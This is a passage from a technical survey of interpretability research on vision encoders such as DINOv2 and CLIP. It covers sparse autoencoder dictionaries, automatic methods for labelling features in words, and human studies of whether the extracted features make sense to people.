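Other work from 2026 suggests that only some features are unstable. In language models, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that a large set of features recurs across runs and a smaller set doesn't. The recurring share fell sharply on a model with random weights, so most of the recurrence depends on what the model learned. Features that didn't recur could still have plausible explanations. Brzozowski and Chung's remedy is to tie each entry's encoder weights to its direction in the dictionary. In *Aligned Training* (2026), this improved agreement between seeds on the language model Gemma 2.

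*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) adds a stricter comparison for DINOv2, which requires matched features to have similar directions and similar effects on the output when removed. The share of pairs that meet the output requirement rises from layer 6 to layer 11.

A dictionary can also span several encoders. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains one set of strengths $z$ to rebuild the activations of every model, with a separate dictionary for each:

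$$\hat A^{(m)}=Z\,D^{(m)}$$

If entry 40 stands for a dog's ear, row 40 of one dictionary gives its direction in DINOv2 and row 40 of another gives its direction in SigLIP. The two vectors need not be similar or even have the same number of dimensions. This lets researchers compare encoders concept by concept. But the training objective rewards shared entries, so their existence alone doesn't show that dictionaries trained separately on each encoder would contain the same concepts.

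### A dictionary of 32,000 concepts for DINOv2

*Into the Rabbit Hull* is the most detailed application of these methods to a vision encoder so far. Fel and colleagues studied a Base-size DINOv2, which outputs 261 tokens per image: 256 patch tokens, the summary token and four registers, extra tokens that correspond to no part of the image. They trained an archetypal SAE with 32,000 entries, which they call concepts, on 1.4 million ImageNet images. It reconstructs each token from about eight concepts and accounts for over 88% of the variance. Archetypal SAEs are built to be stable, so this one's stability isn't evidence that its 32,000 concepts are the only correct set.

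The dictionary makes it possible to rewrite a linear head in terms of concepts. If $A$ holds the tokens and $W$ the head's weights, then

$$Y=AW^{\top}\approx(ZD)W^{\top}=ZW',\qquad W'=DW^{\top}$$

Each number in $W'$ is the dot product of one concept's direction and one output's weights. Suppose a token contains "long ear" at strength 4 and "grass" at strength 2, and their weights for "rabbit" are 0.5 and 0.1. These two concepts add $4\times0.5+2\times0.1=2.2$ to the rabbit score. A concept's importance for a class is its average strength times its weight for that class. For a linear head, this calculation gives the exact effect of changing a concept's strength, so it measures what the head uses. It leaves out the part of each token that the SAE doesn't reconstruct, which may also affect the score.

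Classification drew on a wide range of concepts, while segmentation and depth estimation relied on narrower groups of concepts with similar directions. Part of this difference comes from the heads, because a classifier with 1,000 outputs can use more directions than a head that predicts one depth.

### "Elsewhere", border and depth concepts

For many ImageNet classes, one of the most important concepts was active almost everywhere except on the object. Fel and colleagues call these "elsewhere" concepts. The one for rabbits is active on the grass around a rabbit but not on the rabbit, and it disappears if the rabbit is removed from the picture. To check that the concept depends on the rabbit, they hid random parts of an image 8,000 times and recorded how strongly the concept was active. The rabbit was the region that had the largest effect on the concept's activation.

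They interpret this as a kind of learned negation, meaning that the object exists but this token isn't part of it. The dependence on a distant object is well supported and, given how attention works, not very surprising. The classifier also averages the patch tokens, so evidence in the lawn tokens counts towards its answer. The negation is less certain, because each token has only about eight concepts. On the rabbit itself, more specific concepts for ears and fur might displace a general "rabbit in this picture" concept. Looking at the SAE's scores before it discards the small ones would help distinguish these explanations.

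In segmentation, the 50 most important concepts were all active along the edges of objects, such as animals' limbs or the sides of a tower. Their directions also formed a tight cluster in the dictionary.

To study depth, Fel and colleagues altered images in five ways and recorded how the 100 most relevant concepts responded. The alterations included blurring, warping and a median filter that suppresses shadows. The concepts fell into three families:

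- Perspective concepts respond to converging lines and are sensitive to warping.
- Shadow concepts respond to soft changes in light and are sensitive mainly to the median filter.
- Texture concepts respond to changes between fine and coarse detail, and are sensitive to both blurring and the median filter.

Many concepts had mixed profiles, and the five alterations can reveal only the cues they disturb. Still, a mixture of cues fits El Banani and colleagues' finding that DINOv2's errors on depth rarely coincide with its errors on surface orientation.

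Hundreds of concepts appeared only in the registers, while just one appeared only in the summary token. The register concepts seemed to represent properties of the whole image, such as lighting, motion blur and artistic style.

### Problems for the sparse linear picture

Fel and colleagues then used the dictionary to question the hypothesis behind it. Some of their evidence is stronger than the rest.

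Three concepts were active across the entire dataset, encoding whether a token was on the left, on the right or at the bottom of the image. This conflicts with strict sparsity, though allowing a few dense features is a fairly small change to the hypothesis. A linear decoder could recover a patch's exact position almost perfectly up to layer 8, but much less well afterwards. By the last layers, the position information had shrunk to roughly a two-dimensional plane, which agrees with the left-right and top-bottom directions that Hjelkrem-Tan and colleagues found in masked models.

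The dictionary's entries were also more similar to one another than random directions are, and much more similar than those in the nearly perpendicular arrangement, which has a limit of 0.066. The archetypal constraint may have caused some of this similarity, because entries that must be averages of real activations can't spread evenly through the space unless the activations do. An unconstrained SAE trained from several random starts would be a better test of whether DINOv2 itself departs from near-orthogonality.

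Some pairs of concepts, such as white and black shirts, pointed in almost opposite directions. This violates the formal condition, but it would be expected if a feature had a positive and a negative end, because an SAE that allows only positive strengths needs a separate entry for each end.

Fel and colleagues also find, without relying on the SAE, that the patch tokens within one image lie in a low-dimensional set and change smoothly across objects, even after they remove the position information. A sparse dictionary can reproduce such a set, but the linear hypothesis doesn't predict it.

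### Sums of convex mixtures

Their alternative, the Minkowski representation hypothesis, treats concepts as landmarks instead of directions. A convex mixture is an average with non-negative weights that sum to one, and the possible mixtures of a few landmark vectors fill the region between them. A token might be mostly rabbit among the animals, mostly brown among the colours and mostly fluffy among the textures. Its vector is the sum of one mixture from each group:

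$$x=\sum_{i\in S}\ \sum_{j\in T_i}w_{ij}\,a_j,\qquad w_{ij}\ge0,\qquad \sum_{j\in T_i}w_{ij}=1$$

Here the $a_j$ are the landmarks (the paper calls them archetypes), each $T_i$ is a group of them, and $S$ is the small set of groups in use. The name comes from the Minkowski sum, the set of all points formed by adding one point from each of several regions.

The three vectors in the plane show how much the assumption matters. As independent features, equal strengths cancelled and left nothing to read. As landmarks of one group, they form a triangle, and their equal mixture is its centre. Since the weights must sum to one, a reader can recover each of them exactly with

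$$w_i=\frac{1+2\,x\cdot D_i}{3}$$

At the centre $x=0$, so every weight is one third. The vector zero now has a definite meaning.

Attention gives the hypothesis some theoretical support, because each head outputs a convex mixture of value vectors and the layer adds these outputs together. But this is true of any transformer, including an untrained one. The value vectors also change from image to image, and each layer adds its input and the output of an MLP. The argument shows that attention can produce sums of mixtures, but not that a fixed set of meaningful landmarks describes the encoder's final tokens.

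Fel and colleagues offer three pieces of evidence, which they describe as preliminary. The first is that a straight line between two tokens quickly moves away from real data, while a path through neighbouring tokens stays close. The path is nearly guaranteed to stay close because it runs through real tokens. The straight line's departure from the data is hard to reconcile with the simplest form of the hypothesis, because a sum of convex regions is convex and so contains the straight line between any two of its points. The result fits the hypothesis better if different images use different groups, which the paper allows.

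Second, ten landmarks per image reconstruct that image's tokens at least as accurately as the SAE does. But the landmarks are fitted to each image separately, whereas the SAE uses one dictionary for all images. Ten ordinary directions fitted to each image might do just as well. Third, when the researchers clustered the landmarks' weights, they formed blocks, as separate groups would. Clustering tends to make blocks visible in many kinds of data, so this result would be more convincing with a shuffled control for comparison.

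Activations from one layer can't settle the matter, because different sets of parts can add up to the same region. A regular hexagon, for instance, is the sum of three line segments, but also of a triangle and its mirror image. Fel and colleagues therefore suggest using attention weights and earlier layers to find the groups. One could check whether groups recovered from the tokens match the contributions of particular heads. Another useful test would be to fit landmarks shared by all images and compare them on new images with a sparse dictionary of the same size. The hypotheses also differ on steering, which means pushing an activation towards a concept, because the push can overshoot a landmark but not a direction.

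### Local and global features

Even if directions are the right units, a feature may be active at one patch while the evidence for it is in another. Ro and colleagues tried to measure this for CLIP, focusing on outlier tokens. These are a few patch tokens with very large values that tend to appear in plain background areas and carry information about the whole image.

Their method compares two crops of an image, shifted by one patch. Most patches appear in both crops with identical pixels, but their positions and surroundings differ slightly. For each SAE feature, they take the five images that activate it most and map its activity over the shared patches in each crop. They then calculate the earth mover's distance, the average distance the activity in one map would have to move to match the other. Dividing this by the diagonal of the grid gives the Contextual Dependency Score. On a shared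 grid of 13 × 13 patches, if a feature is active on a single patch and that activity moves three patches sideways between crops, the score is $3/(13\sqrt2)\approx0.16$.

Most features scored close to zero, and a separate group scored higher. Ro and colleagues call the first group local and the second global, and they chose the cutoff for each model from its distribution of scores. In the Base model, 7,247 of the 24,576 features were global. The global features were weakly active on ordinary tokens and very active on outlier tokens.

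They then removed each group from the patch tokens and trained new linear probes. Each cell lists the results for the original tokens, tokens without global features and tokens without local features, in that order. Lower depth error is better.

| CLIP model | ImageNet accuracy (%) | ADE20K overlap (%) | NYUv2 depth error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 74.8 / 75.5 / 64.9 | 25.9 / 26.0 / 11.7 | 0.884 / 0.862 / 0.948 |
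| Large | 80.8 / 81.3 / 78.3 | 26.7 / 26.4 / 13.9 | 0.803 / 0.799 / 0.888 |
| Large, 336 pixels | 80.7 / 82.1 / 82.9 | 24.9 / 24.0 / 15.5 | 0.806 / 0.789 / 0.883 |

Segmentation depends heavily on the local features, as it did in DINOv2, SigLIP 2 and DeiT III. However, the local group is much larger, and the study didn't remove random groups of the same size for comparison. The depth probe still received the unaltered summary token, so it kept a source of global information.

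In the last row, removing either group improves classification. Removal can't add information about the image, so the remaining features must have become easier for a linear probe to read. A drop in accuracy after removal is therefore better evidence about a group's role than a gain is.

The score measures whether a feature's activity moves when the context changes, which isn't quite the same as how much of the image the feature depends on. An "elsewhere" concept depends on an object that may be far away, but it would probably count as local, because it is active over most of the background and shifting the crop by one patch would hardly change that pattern.

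## Describing features in words

Sparse autoencoders learn dictionary entries without names. Fel and colleagues named concepts such as "elsewhere" by studying the images where each was active, but doing this for all 32,000 entries would take too long. Researchers have therefore built methods that label neurons, attention heads and directions automatically, mostly using CLIP's text encoder.

A unit's label can name what the unit responds to, what it pushes the output towards, or both. For example, the "elsewhere" concept for rabbits is active on grass and raises the score for "rabbit", so its label could be "grass", for where it is active, or "rabbit", for its effect on the output.

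### Matching neurons to words through images

Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, label the neurons of any vision network by what activates them. Their method has three steps:

1. CLIP embeds a set of images and a list of candidate words. The dot products form a table with one row per image and one column per word.
2. The network under study processes the same images. Averaging a neuron's activation over all positions in an image gives one number per image.
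3. The neuron's label is the word whose column best matches these numbers.

Comparing the numbers by cosine similarity works badly, probably because it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the neuron. A better score uses only the set $B$ of images that activate it most:

$$\log p(t\mid B)-\lambda\log p(t),\qquad p(t\mid B)=\prod_{x\in B}p(t\mid x)$$

Here $p(t\mid x)$ is the probability CLIP assigns to word $t$ for image $x$, and the second term penalises words that fit most neurons equally well. In the final version, an image belongs to $B$ with probability $m$, which falls from 0.998 for the most activating image to 0.97 for the hundredth. Each factor becomes $1+m\,(p(t\mid x)-1)$, which can't fall below $1-m$. If the hundredth image doesn't fit the word at all, it multiplies the product by 0.03 instead of nearly zero, so one odd image is less likely to rule out a good word.

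Each output neuron of a classifier stands for a known class, so its label can be checked directly. With the 1,000 ImageNet class names as candidates, the method labelled 95.0% of a ResNet-50's output neurons correctly, compared with 15.9% for cosine similarity. Labels for hidden neurons are harder to check. Two evaluators judged the labels of 500 hidden neurons against each neuron's ten most activating images and gave them an average score of 65.5%, counting "maybe" as half. In a later study, paid raters gave the labels 3.57 out of 5, but gave randomly chosen words 2.61.

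These ratings concern only the strongest activations. Images sampled from the top 5% were often only loosely related to the label. In one test of what neurons contribute, Oikarinen and Weng took the hidden neuron that added most to each image's predicted class and guessed the class from that neuron's label alone. They were right for 10.3% of images, compared with 0.1% by chance, so a label for what activates a neuron also carries some information about its effect.

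### Text directions for CLIP's attention heads

In CLIP's own encoder, a label can describe a contribution directly, because the parts that add up to the image embedding lie in the same space as the text vectors. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, write the embedding of image $I$ as

$$M(I)=P\,z^{0}_{\text{cls}}+\sum_{l,h,i}c_{i,l,h}+\sum_{l}P\,[\mathrm{MLP}^{l}]_{\text{cls}},\qquad c_{i,l,h}=P\,\alpha_i^{l,h}\,W_{VO}^{l,h}\,z_i^{l-1}$$

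The matrix $P$ maps the summary token into the shared space. Each $c_{i,l,h}$ is what head $h$ of layer $l$ takes from token $i$: the token's vector $z_i^{l-1}$, transformed by the head's value and output weights $W_{VO}$ and scaled by the attention weight $\alpha$. (The formula leaves out layer normalisation.)

Few of these terms have much direct effect on classification. Replacing every MLP term with its average over ImageNet lowered the Large model's zero-shot accuracy only from 75.3% to 74.1%, and doing the same for all attention layers except the last four also changed little. That leaves the 64 heads in the last four layers to label, although earlier layers still affect their inputs.

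Summing a head's terms over all tokens gives one vector per image. An algorithm called TextSpan then chooses descriptions from a pool of 3,498 sentences generated by ChatGPT. In each round, it does the following:

- It multiplies every text vector by the head's output for every image, and picks the text whose products vary most across images.
- It removes the component along the chosen text from all the head outputs and all the text vectors.

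Suppose a head's outputs for four images are $(2,1)$, $(2,-1)$, $(-2,1)$ and $(-2,-1)$, where the first coordinate tracks redness and the second tracks size. The pool has "red" at $(1,0)$, "crimson" at $(0.8,0.6)$ and "large" at $(0,1)$. The outputs' dot products with these vectors have variances of 4, 2.92 and 1, so TextSpan picks "red", which has the highest variance. Removing that direction leaves "crimson" at $(0,0.6)$ and "large" at $(0,1)$, so TextSpan picks "large" next. If the pool lacked "large", TextSpan would pick "crimson" instead and label the size direction with a colour.

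For some heads, the top descriptions shared an obvious theme, such as colours, numbers or places. When Gandelsman and colleagues replaced each head's output with its projection onto 60 chosen descriptions, accuracy was still 72.8%. This is weaker evidence for the labels than it seems, because each head in this model can write to only 64 dimensions, and almost any 60 directions would cover most of them. The ChatGPT sentences also gave higher accuracy than random directions or common English words at every set size tested, down to ten descriptions per head, which is stronger evidence.

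The labels also helped to remove a misleading cue. The Waterbirds dataset places water birds and land birds on water or land backgrounds, and models tend to misclassify water birds on land and land birds on water. Gandelsman and colleagues used the labels to find heads that represent location, and replaced those heads' direct contributions with averages. The table shows accuracy on the combination of bird and background with the lowest accuracy.

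| CLIP model | Unchanged (%) | Ten random heads removed, best of five trials (%) | Location heads removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 45.6 | 52.3 | 57.5 |
| Large | 47.7 | 57.7 | 72.9 |
| Huge | 37.2 | 37.0 | 43.3 |

Removing the location heads did 15 points better than the best random choice in the Large model, and 5 or 6 points better in the others. This supports the claim that these heads contribute information about the background, though they may contribute other information too.

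A person still had to read the descriptions and decide on each head's theme. *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) applied TextSpan to six CLIP models and used ChatGPT to choose the themes, with five hand-labelled heads as examples.

### An embedding as a sum of words

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, describe the final embedding of an image instead of the parts of the network. SpLiCE resembles a sparse autoencoder, but with a dictionary of text vectors fixed in advance. For an image embedding $z$, it solves

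$$\min_{w\ge0}\ \lVert Cw-z\rVert_2^2+2\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1$$

The columns of $C$ are the text vectors of 10,000 words and 5,000 two-word phrases common in web captions. The penalty $\lambda$ sets most of the weights in $w$ to zero, typically leaving 5 to 20 words. To compensate for the modality gap, the method first subtracts the average image vector from $z$ and the average text vector from each column of $C$.

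Such a sum makes sense only if CLIP's embeddings combine concepts roughly linearly. To test this, Bhalla and colleagues placed two ImageNet photographs in opposite corners of a blank image and fitted the combined image's embedding as a weighted sum of the two photographs' embeddings. Both weights were near a half, but the cosine similarity between the fitted and actual embeddings was only 0.76. The fit therefore leaves $1-0.76^2$, or about 42%, of the squared length unexplained, although shrinking the photographs may account for some of this.

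With 20 to 35 words per image, the rebuilt embeddings did nearly as well as the originals in some zero-shot tests (66% compared with 67% for the originals on the scene dataset SUN397) and clearly worse in others (83% compared with 92% on VOC 2007). Editing the words had fairly specific effects. On photographs of faces, removing the words for glasses lowered zero-shot accuracy at detecting glasses from 88% to 69%, but accuracy on gender fell only from 97% to 96%.

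Yet the rebuilt vectors were not very similar to the originals. The word dictionary often scored no higher on cosine similarity than a dictionary of random vectors.

### Labels from the weights alone

TextSpan's labels depend on the images used to collect the head outputs. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, avoid this by analysing the weights. Their method, SITH, applies singular value decomposition to each head's matrix:

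$$W_{VO}=U\Sigma V^{\top}$$

Each column of $U$ is a direction the head reads from a token, and the matching column of $V$ is the direction it writes in response. The singular value in $\Sigma$ gives the strength of the connection. A head in the Large model has 64 such pairs, so SITH can label several functions within one head.

The simplest label for a written direction is the nearest word. Earlier work named the features of sparse autoencoders this way, by comparing each dictionary vector with CLIP's text vectors. *CFM* (2026) objects that this ignores how concepts depend on one another, and first offsets the vector of a narrower concept by those of its broader parent concepts. Gentile and colleagues point out that if a direction stands for a red apple and the vocabulary has only "red" and "apple", the nearest word captures just half of it. They therefore build a positive sum of several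 words. At each step, their algorithm adds the word vector $g$ with the highest score

$$r\cdot g+\frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{j\in S}g\cdot g_j$$

where $r$ is the part of the direction not yet explained and $S$ is the set of words already chosen. The second term favours words similar to the earlier choices. For one direction in the last layer, the result included "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds".

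The second term makes labels easier to read, but it can make them look more coherent than the direction is. When Gentile and colleagues had a language model rate the coherence of the word lists, the ratings therefore partly reflected the effect of this term. Without it, the lists reconstructed the directions better but were less coherent.

A label derived from weights describes what a head can write, but whether the head writes it for a given image depends on the tokens and the attention weights. Flipping the signs of a matching pair of columns in $U$ and $V$ also leaves the matrix unchanged, so a positive sum of words describes a direction under only one of its two possible signs.

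On Waterbirds, Gentile and colleagues raised the Large model's worst-group accuracy from 47.9% to 70.6% by setting the singular values of background-related directions to zero. In their comparison, removing whole heads chosen with TextSpan gave 68.0%, and removing random directions gave 45.1%. Suppressing unsafe content worked less well, and the share of unsafe captions that retrieved the matching safe image in the top ten results rose only from 29.3% to 29.5%. The labels may have missed many of the relevant directions, or other parts of the encoder may supply the same content.

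### Borrowing labels for encoders without text

DINOv2 has no text encoder, so its vectors can't be compared with words directly. One way around this is to map them into CLIP's space. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) trains a linear map, with a constant offset, to predict CLIP's embedding of an image from a classifier's features, and then looks for the descriptions closest to the prediction. The map is likely to lose any information in the classifier's features that doesn't help predict CLIP's embedding.

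Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, borrow labels from a language model instead. They start with sparse autoencoders trained on a language model's activations for text, whose features already have written descriptions. They then build a VLM by training a linear projector between a frozen vision encoder and the frozen language model, with the loss

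$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{CE}}+\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{l\in M}\big\lVert \mathrm{SAE}_l(e^{l})-e^{l}\big\rVert_2^2$$

The first term is the usual loss for producing the right caption or answer. For each layer $l$ in the set $M$, the second term penalises image tokens $e^l$ that the text autoencoder at that layer can't rebuild. After training, an image token that activates the text feature for "dog" gets that feature's description. According to a language model used as judge, the added term more than tripled how often the most active features matched something in the image.

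For features that matched an object, Kravets and colleagues checked whether the most active token lay inside the object's bounding box. With the language model Gemma-2-2B, the token was inside the box 92.7% of the time for DINOv2, 70.2% for I-JEPA and 20.1% for CLIP. DINOv2 and I-JEPA were trained without text, so an encoder doesn't need text training to represent local information that fits a language model's features.

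CLIP's low score is harder to interpret. The test uses only the most active token, and Ro and colleagues found that CLIP gathers information about the whole image in a few background tokens. One of these could be the most active even if the tokens on the object also represent it. Michalkiewicz and colleagues were able to read a small target's colour and shape from CLIP's patch tokens, which suggests that these tokens hold plenty of local information.

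A label obtained this way also partly reflects the projector, whose training on more than a million examples pushes it to produce vectors that resemble text features. An active "dog" feature therefore shows that a linear map, followed by layers of the language model, can turn DINOv2's token into a vector that activates this text feature. It doesn't show that DINOv2 has a separate feature for dogs. Still, adding or subtracting text features at chosen image tokens changed which objects the VLM described, and improved on methods that use only visual features by 35% for removing objects and 47% for replacing them.

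### Missing words and features without names

Some features have no short name, but a labelling method still returns its best candidate. Oikarinen and Weng found a first-layer neuron that seemed to detect stripes but was labelled "zebra". A neuron that detects blue was labelled "underwater", an error that human annotators also made. Another responded to white backgrounds, which the method missed. By their cutoff, 20 to 30% of neurons in the two networks had no simple explanation.

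Sometimes it takes a list of words to describe a feature. For one direction, SITH returned "two girls", "doublepack", "two combatants", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards". The direction seems to represent pairs of things, but the reader has to infer this from what the phrases have in common.

Vocabularies also have gaps. SpLiCE's 15,000 entries lack many ImageNet species, such as the red-breasted merganser, and adding the class names improved accuracy considerably. The method can get around some gaps by combining words, as when it described curly-coated retrievers with "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog". But the same flexibility can produce misleading words. For photographs of kimonos, one of the top concepts was "doll", although every photograph showed a real person. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to a bias in CLIP or in its training captions. Alternatively, "doll" may have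 helped to fit a part of the vector that no available word described better.

The quality of CLIP-Dissect's labels depends heavily on the word list. For output neurons, the average similarity between its labels and the true class names, measured with a separate sentence encoder, was 0.42 with a list of 3,000 common words, 0.53 with 20,000, and 0.97 with the class names themselves. No such list of correct labels is available for hidden neurons. When a head has no clear theme, Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that the pool of descriptions may lack the right one, that the head may have no coherent role, or that it may have one only in combination with other heads.

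### CLIP's text as the judge of CLIP's images

TextSpan, SpLiCE and SITH all use CLIP's text vectors to describe its image vectors, then test the descriptions largely by zero-shot classification, which uses the same text vectors. A larger vocabulary would not answer the objection that this is circular. If part of an image vector is perpendicular to every text vector, it gets no label, and deleting it changes no comparison between captions, so the labels would look complete whatever that part contained. With 15,000 words in 512 dimensions, probably no direction is exactly perpendicular to all their vectors. But text vectors vary much less along some directions than others, so the problem remains in a milder form.

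Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026), in *Discarded or Unreachable?*, give an example of information that text fails to reach. They tested ten encoders on photographs of two objects and asked which object was on the left. For an image $I$ and its mirror image $FI$, they computed

$$z^-(I)=\tfrac12\big(z(I)-z(FI)\big)$$

Any linear score that distinguishes a photograph from its mirror image has to use this part of the embedding. Linear probes read the arrangement from it with 77 to 99% accuracy. The best of 22 ordinary ways to phrase the relation scored 48 to 56%, where chance is 50%. A search through a million captions left nine of the ten encoders near chance. For the tenth, a convolutional CLIP, it found a pair of captions that scored 68%. (The result holds for simple scenes. In cluttered photographs, the probes failed on the whole-image embedding too.)

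The left-right information was inside the space that captions occupy. The best single direction within the 128 main dimensions of caption vectors reached 69 to 97%. A weighted sum of captions could therefore reproduce the left-right direction even if none of those captions was about left and right. This is a problem for methods that judge a label by how well its words rebuild a vector, because the words may rebuild the vector accurately and still describe it poorly.

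Bhalla and colleagues defend the low similarity between their rebuilt vectors and the originals by arguing that CLIP also encodes non-semantic "noise", such as camera orientation and lighting, which a list of concepts should leave out. However, semantic and non-semantic properties are hard to separate, since their own decompositions include "macro shot" and a term for black-and-white photographs. A property that captions rarely mention can also matter for other uses of an encoder's vectors, as JPEG compression did in Ramos and colleagues' nearest-neighbour tests.

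SpLiCE also passed a test that doesn't involve text. Linear probes trained on the original embeddings of CIFAR-100 images reached 97% accuracy on those embeddings and 96% on versions rebuilt from about six words. On another dataset, accuracy was 88.3% for both the original embeddings and versions rebuilt from four words. Accuracy barely depended on the number of words, which suggests that the tests were too easy to reveal what the words leave out.

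The Waterbirds results are a better defence against the charge of circularity. The true species of a bird doesn't depend on CLIP's text encoder, so removing the heads chosen by their labels could have failed to help. CLIP-Dissect also avoids some of this circularity when it labels a different network, because the known classes of output neurons provide an independent check. It still shares CLIP's weaknesses, and Oikarinen and Weng expect it to struggle in specialised fields such as astronomy.

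The objection matters little to someone who uses CLIP only to compare images with captions. But a linear probe or a language model that receives the patch tokens may well use information that such comparisons can't detect. Labels based on CLIP's text vectors could then miss features that the probe or language model relies on.

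## Testing whether extracted features make sense to people

Because labelling methods name even features with no clear meaning, finding out how many features make sense takes a test that a feature can fail. Researchers have measured three properties:

- **Coherence:** the images that activate the feature most look alike.
- **Prediction:** a person who has studied those images can say where the feature will be active in a new one.
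- **Naming:** a person can describe the feature, and other people describe it in a similar way.

A feature can have one of these properties without the others. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) looked for the sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature that best matched the label "sports ball". The four photographs that activated it most were all related to tennis, but one showed no ball. The feature is coherent, but anyone who took it for a ball detector would wrongly expect it to activate on photographs of football.

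### Scoring coherence

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, measure coherence with a monosemanticity score. It is the average similarity between pairs of images, weighted by how strongly both images activate the feature:

$$\mathrm{MS}=\frac{\sum_{n\ne m}a_n a_m s_{nm}}{\sum_{n\ne m}a_n a_m}$$

Here $a_n$ is the feature's activation on image $n$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $s_{nm}$ is the cosine similarity of the two images' DINOv2 embeddings. To check the score against human judgment, people compared two sets of images and chose the one more focused on one thing. Across 1,000 questions, the majority answer agreed with the score 79.0% of the time. Agreement was 93.5% when the two sets' scores differed by 0.8 to 0.9, but only 55.7% when they differed by less than 0.1.

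In every CLIP layer tested, the best original neuron scored 0.01. In BatchTopK SAEs with no more entries than the layer has neurons, the best feature scored between 0.57 and 0.73, and with 64 times as many entries it scored 1.00. The 1.00 means little because it is the maximum over tens of thousands of features, and a feature active on just two near-identical photographs would reach it.

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found far lower average scores, from 0.0004 to 0.106. They note that their SAEs take patch tokens as input, whereas the earlier ones took whole-image vectors, but a difference in the formula probably matters more. They used the equation printed by Pach and colleagues, which divides by the number of image pairs instead of by the total weight. Under this equation, a feature fully active on 1% of images, with an average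 similarity of 0.9 among them, scores only $0.9\times0.01^2=0.00009$, so the printed equation can't have produced scores near 1 for sparse features. It also penalises sparsity directly, and in all nine combinations of encoder and dataset they tested, the densest SAE scored highest and the sparsest scored lowest.

Klotz and colleagues found that the average monosemanticity score was nearly the same for trained SAEs, an untrained SAE and random activations, so a good average isn't evidence that an SAE has learned anything. The score wasn't designed to be averaged over a whole dictionary, and the user study supports using it to compare two features.

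### A flaw in the earlier human tests

For several years the standard human test was a forced-choice task. Participants saw images that activated a unit strongly and images that activated it weakly, then picked which of two new images would activate it strongly. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used this test on nine models and found that neither larger models nor larger training sets gave more interpretable units.

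In one common test, people see images that activate a unit strongly and images that activate it weakly, then choose which of two new images activates it strongly. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) showed that people can pass this test by elimination. If the weakly activating images are all of corn, people can pick the new image that isn't corn. The researchers replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the range, which carry almost no information about the unit. Participants should then have scored 50%, the same as guessing, but they scored 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. In the original study, participants had scored higher for the ResNet (83%) than for the transformer (80%). After subtracting the elimination scores, the transformer is ahead, with about 26 points to the ResNet's 23.

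### Pointing at features and describing them

Colin and colleagues replaced the forced choice with two tasks and applied them to six vision transformers. Two, one Small and one Base, were trained on class labels. The others were Base versions of DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP. For each model, they trained an SAE on the patch tokens of the last layer they studied, with about 38 features active per token. Using the same 559 ImageNet photographs for every model, they then chose the three features that contributed most to the model's classification of each photograph. This gave about 5,900 different features in all.

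Participants saw a synthetic image that activates the feature, nine photographs that activate it strongly, and heatmaps showing where it is active. In the pointing task, they clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. In the naming task, they described the feature in a sentence and rated their confidence. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 participants, after excluding people who failed practice or attention checks.

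A click's score depends on the heatmap for the new photograph. Let $p$ be the share of pixels with a lower value than the clicked one, and $p_\mu$ the share with a value below the map's mean. The score is

$$s=\begin{cases}0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p<p_\mu\\[2mm] 0.5+0.5\,\dfrac{p-p_\mu}{1-p_\mu} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

so a click on a pixel of average value scores 0.5, which the paper calls chance. Suppose a compact feature leaves 90% of pixels below the mean and a diffuse one leaves 60%. A click that beats 95% of pixels scores 0.75 on the compact feature and 0.94 on the diffuse one.

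The anchor differs somewhat from the average score of a random click, which is $0.75-0.5\,p_\mu$, or 0.30 for the compact feature and 0.45 for the diffuse one. The scale is therefore harsher on compact features, which matters for a result below.

For the naming task, plausibility is the average CLIP similarity between a description and crops of the nine photographs. Agreement is the average similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature. The table gives medians, with pointing scores multiplied by 100. RISE and HSIC are methods of making the heatmaps, and the main results use RISE.

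| Model | Pointing, RISE | Pointing, HSIC | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, Base | 86.0 | 73.8 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| Supervised, Small | 80.3 | 69.2 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 72.2 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 72.4 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 57.8 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 64.9 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

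All four foundation encoders score below the supervised model of the same size on pointing, plausibility and agreement. On pointing, the gap is about 6 points for CLIP and DINOv3 and 15 for SigLIP and DINOv2. On plausibility, where chance is 0.19, the supervised Base model scores 0.083 above chance, CLIP 0.076 and SigLIP 0.063. Scoring the same clicks against HSIC heatmaps cuts DINOv3's gap to 1.4 points and puts both DINOv3 and CLIP ahead of the Small supervised model. The large gaps for SigLIP and DINOv2 therefore seem reliable, while those for CLIP and DINOv3 are modest and depend somewhat on the method.

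People were most confident about DINOv2's features, although they agreed least about what those features were. A researcher who finds the top images for a DINOv2 feature easy to interpret may well be wrong about what the feature represents.

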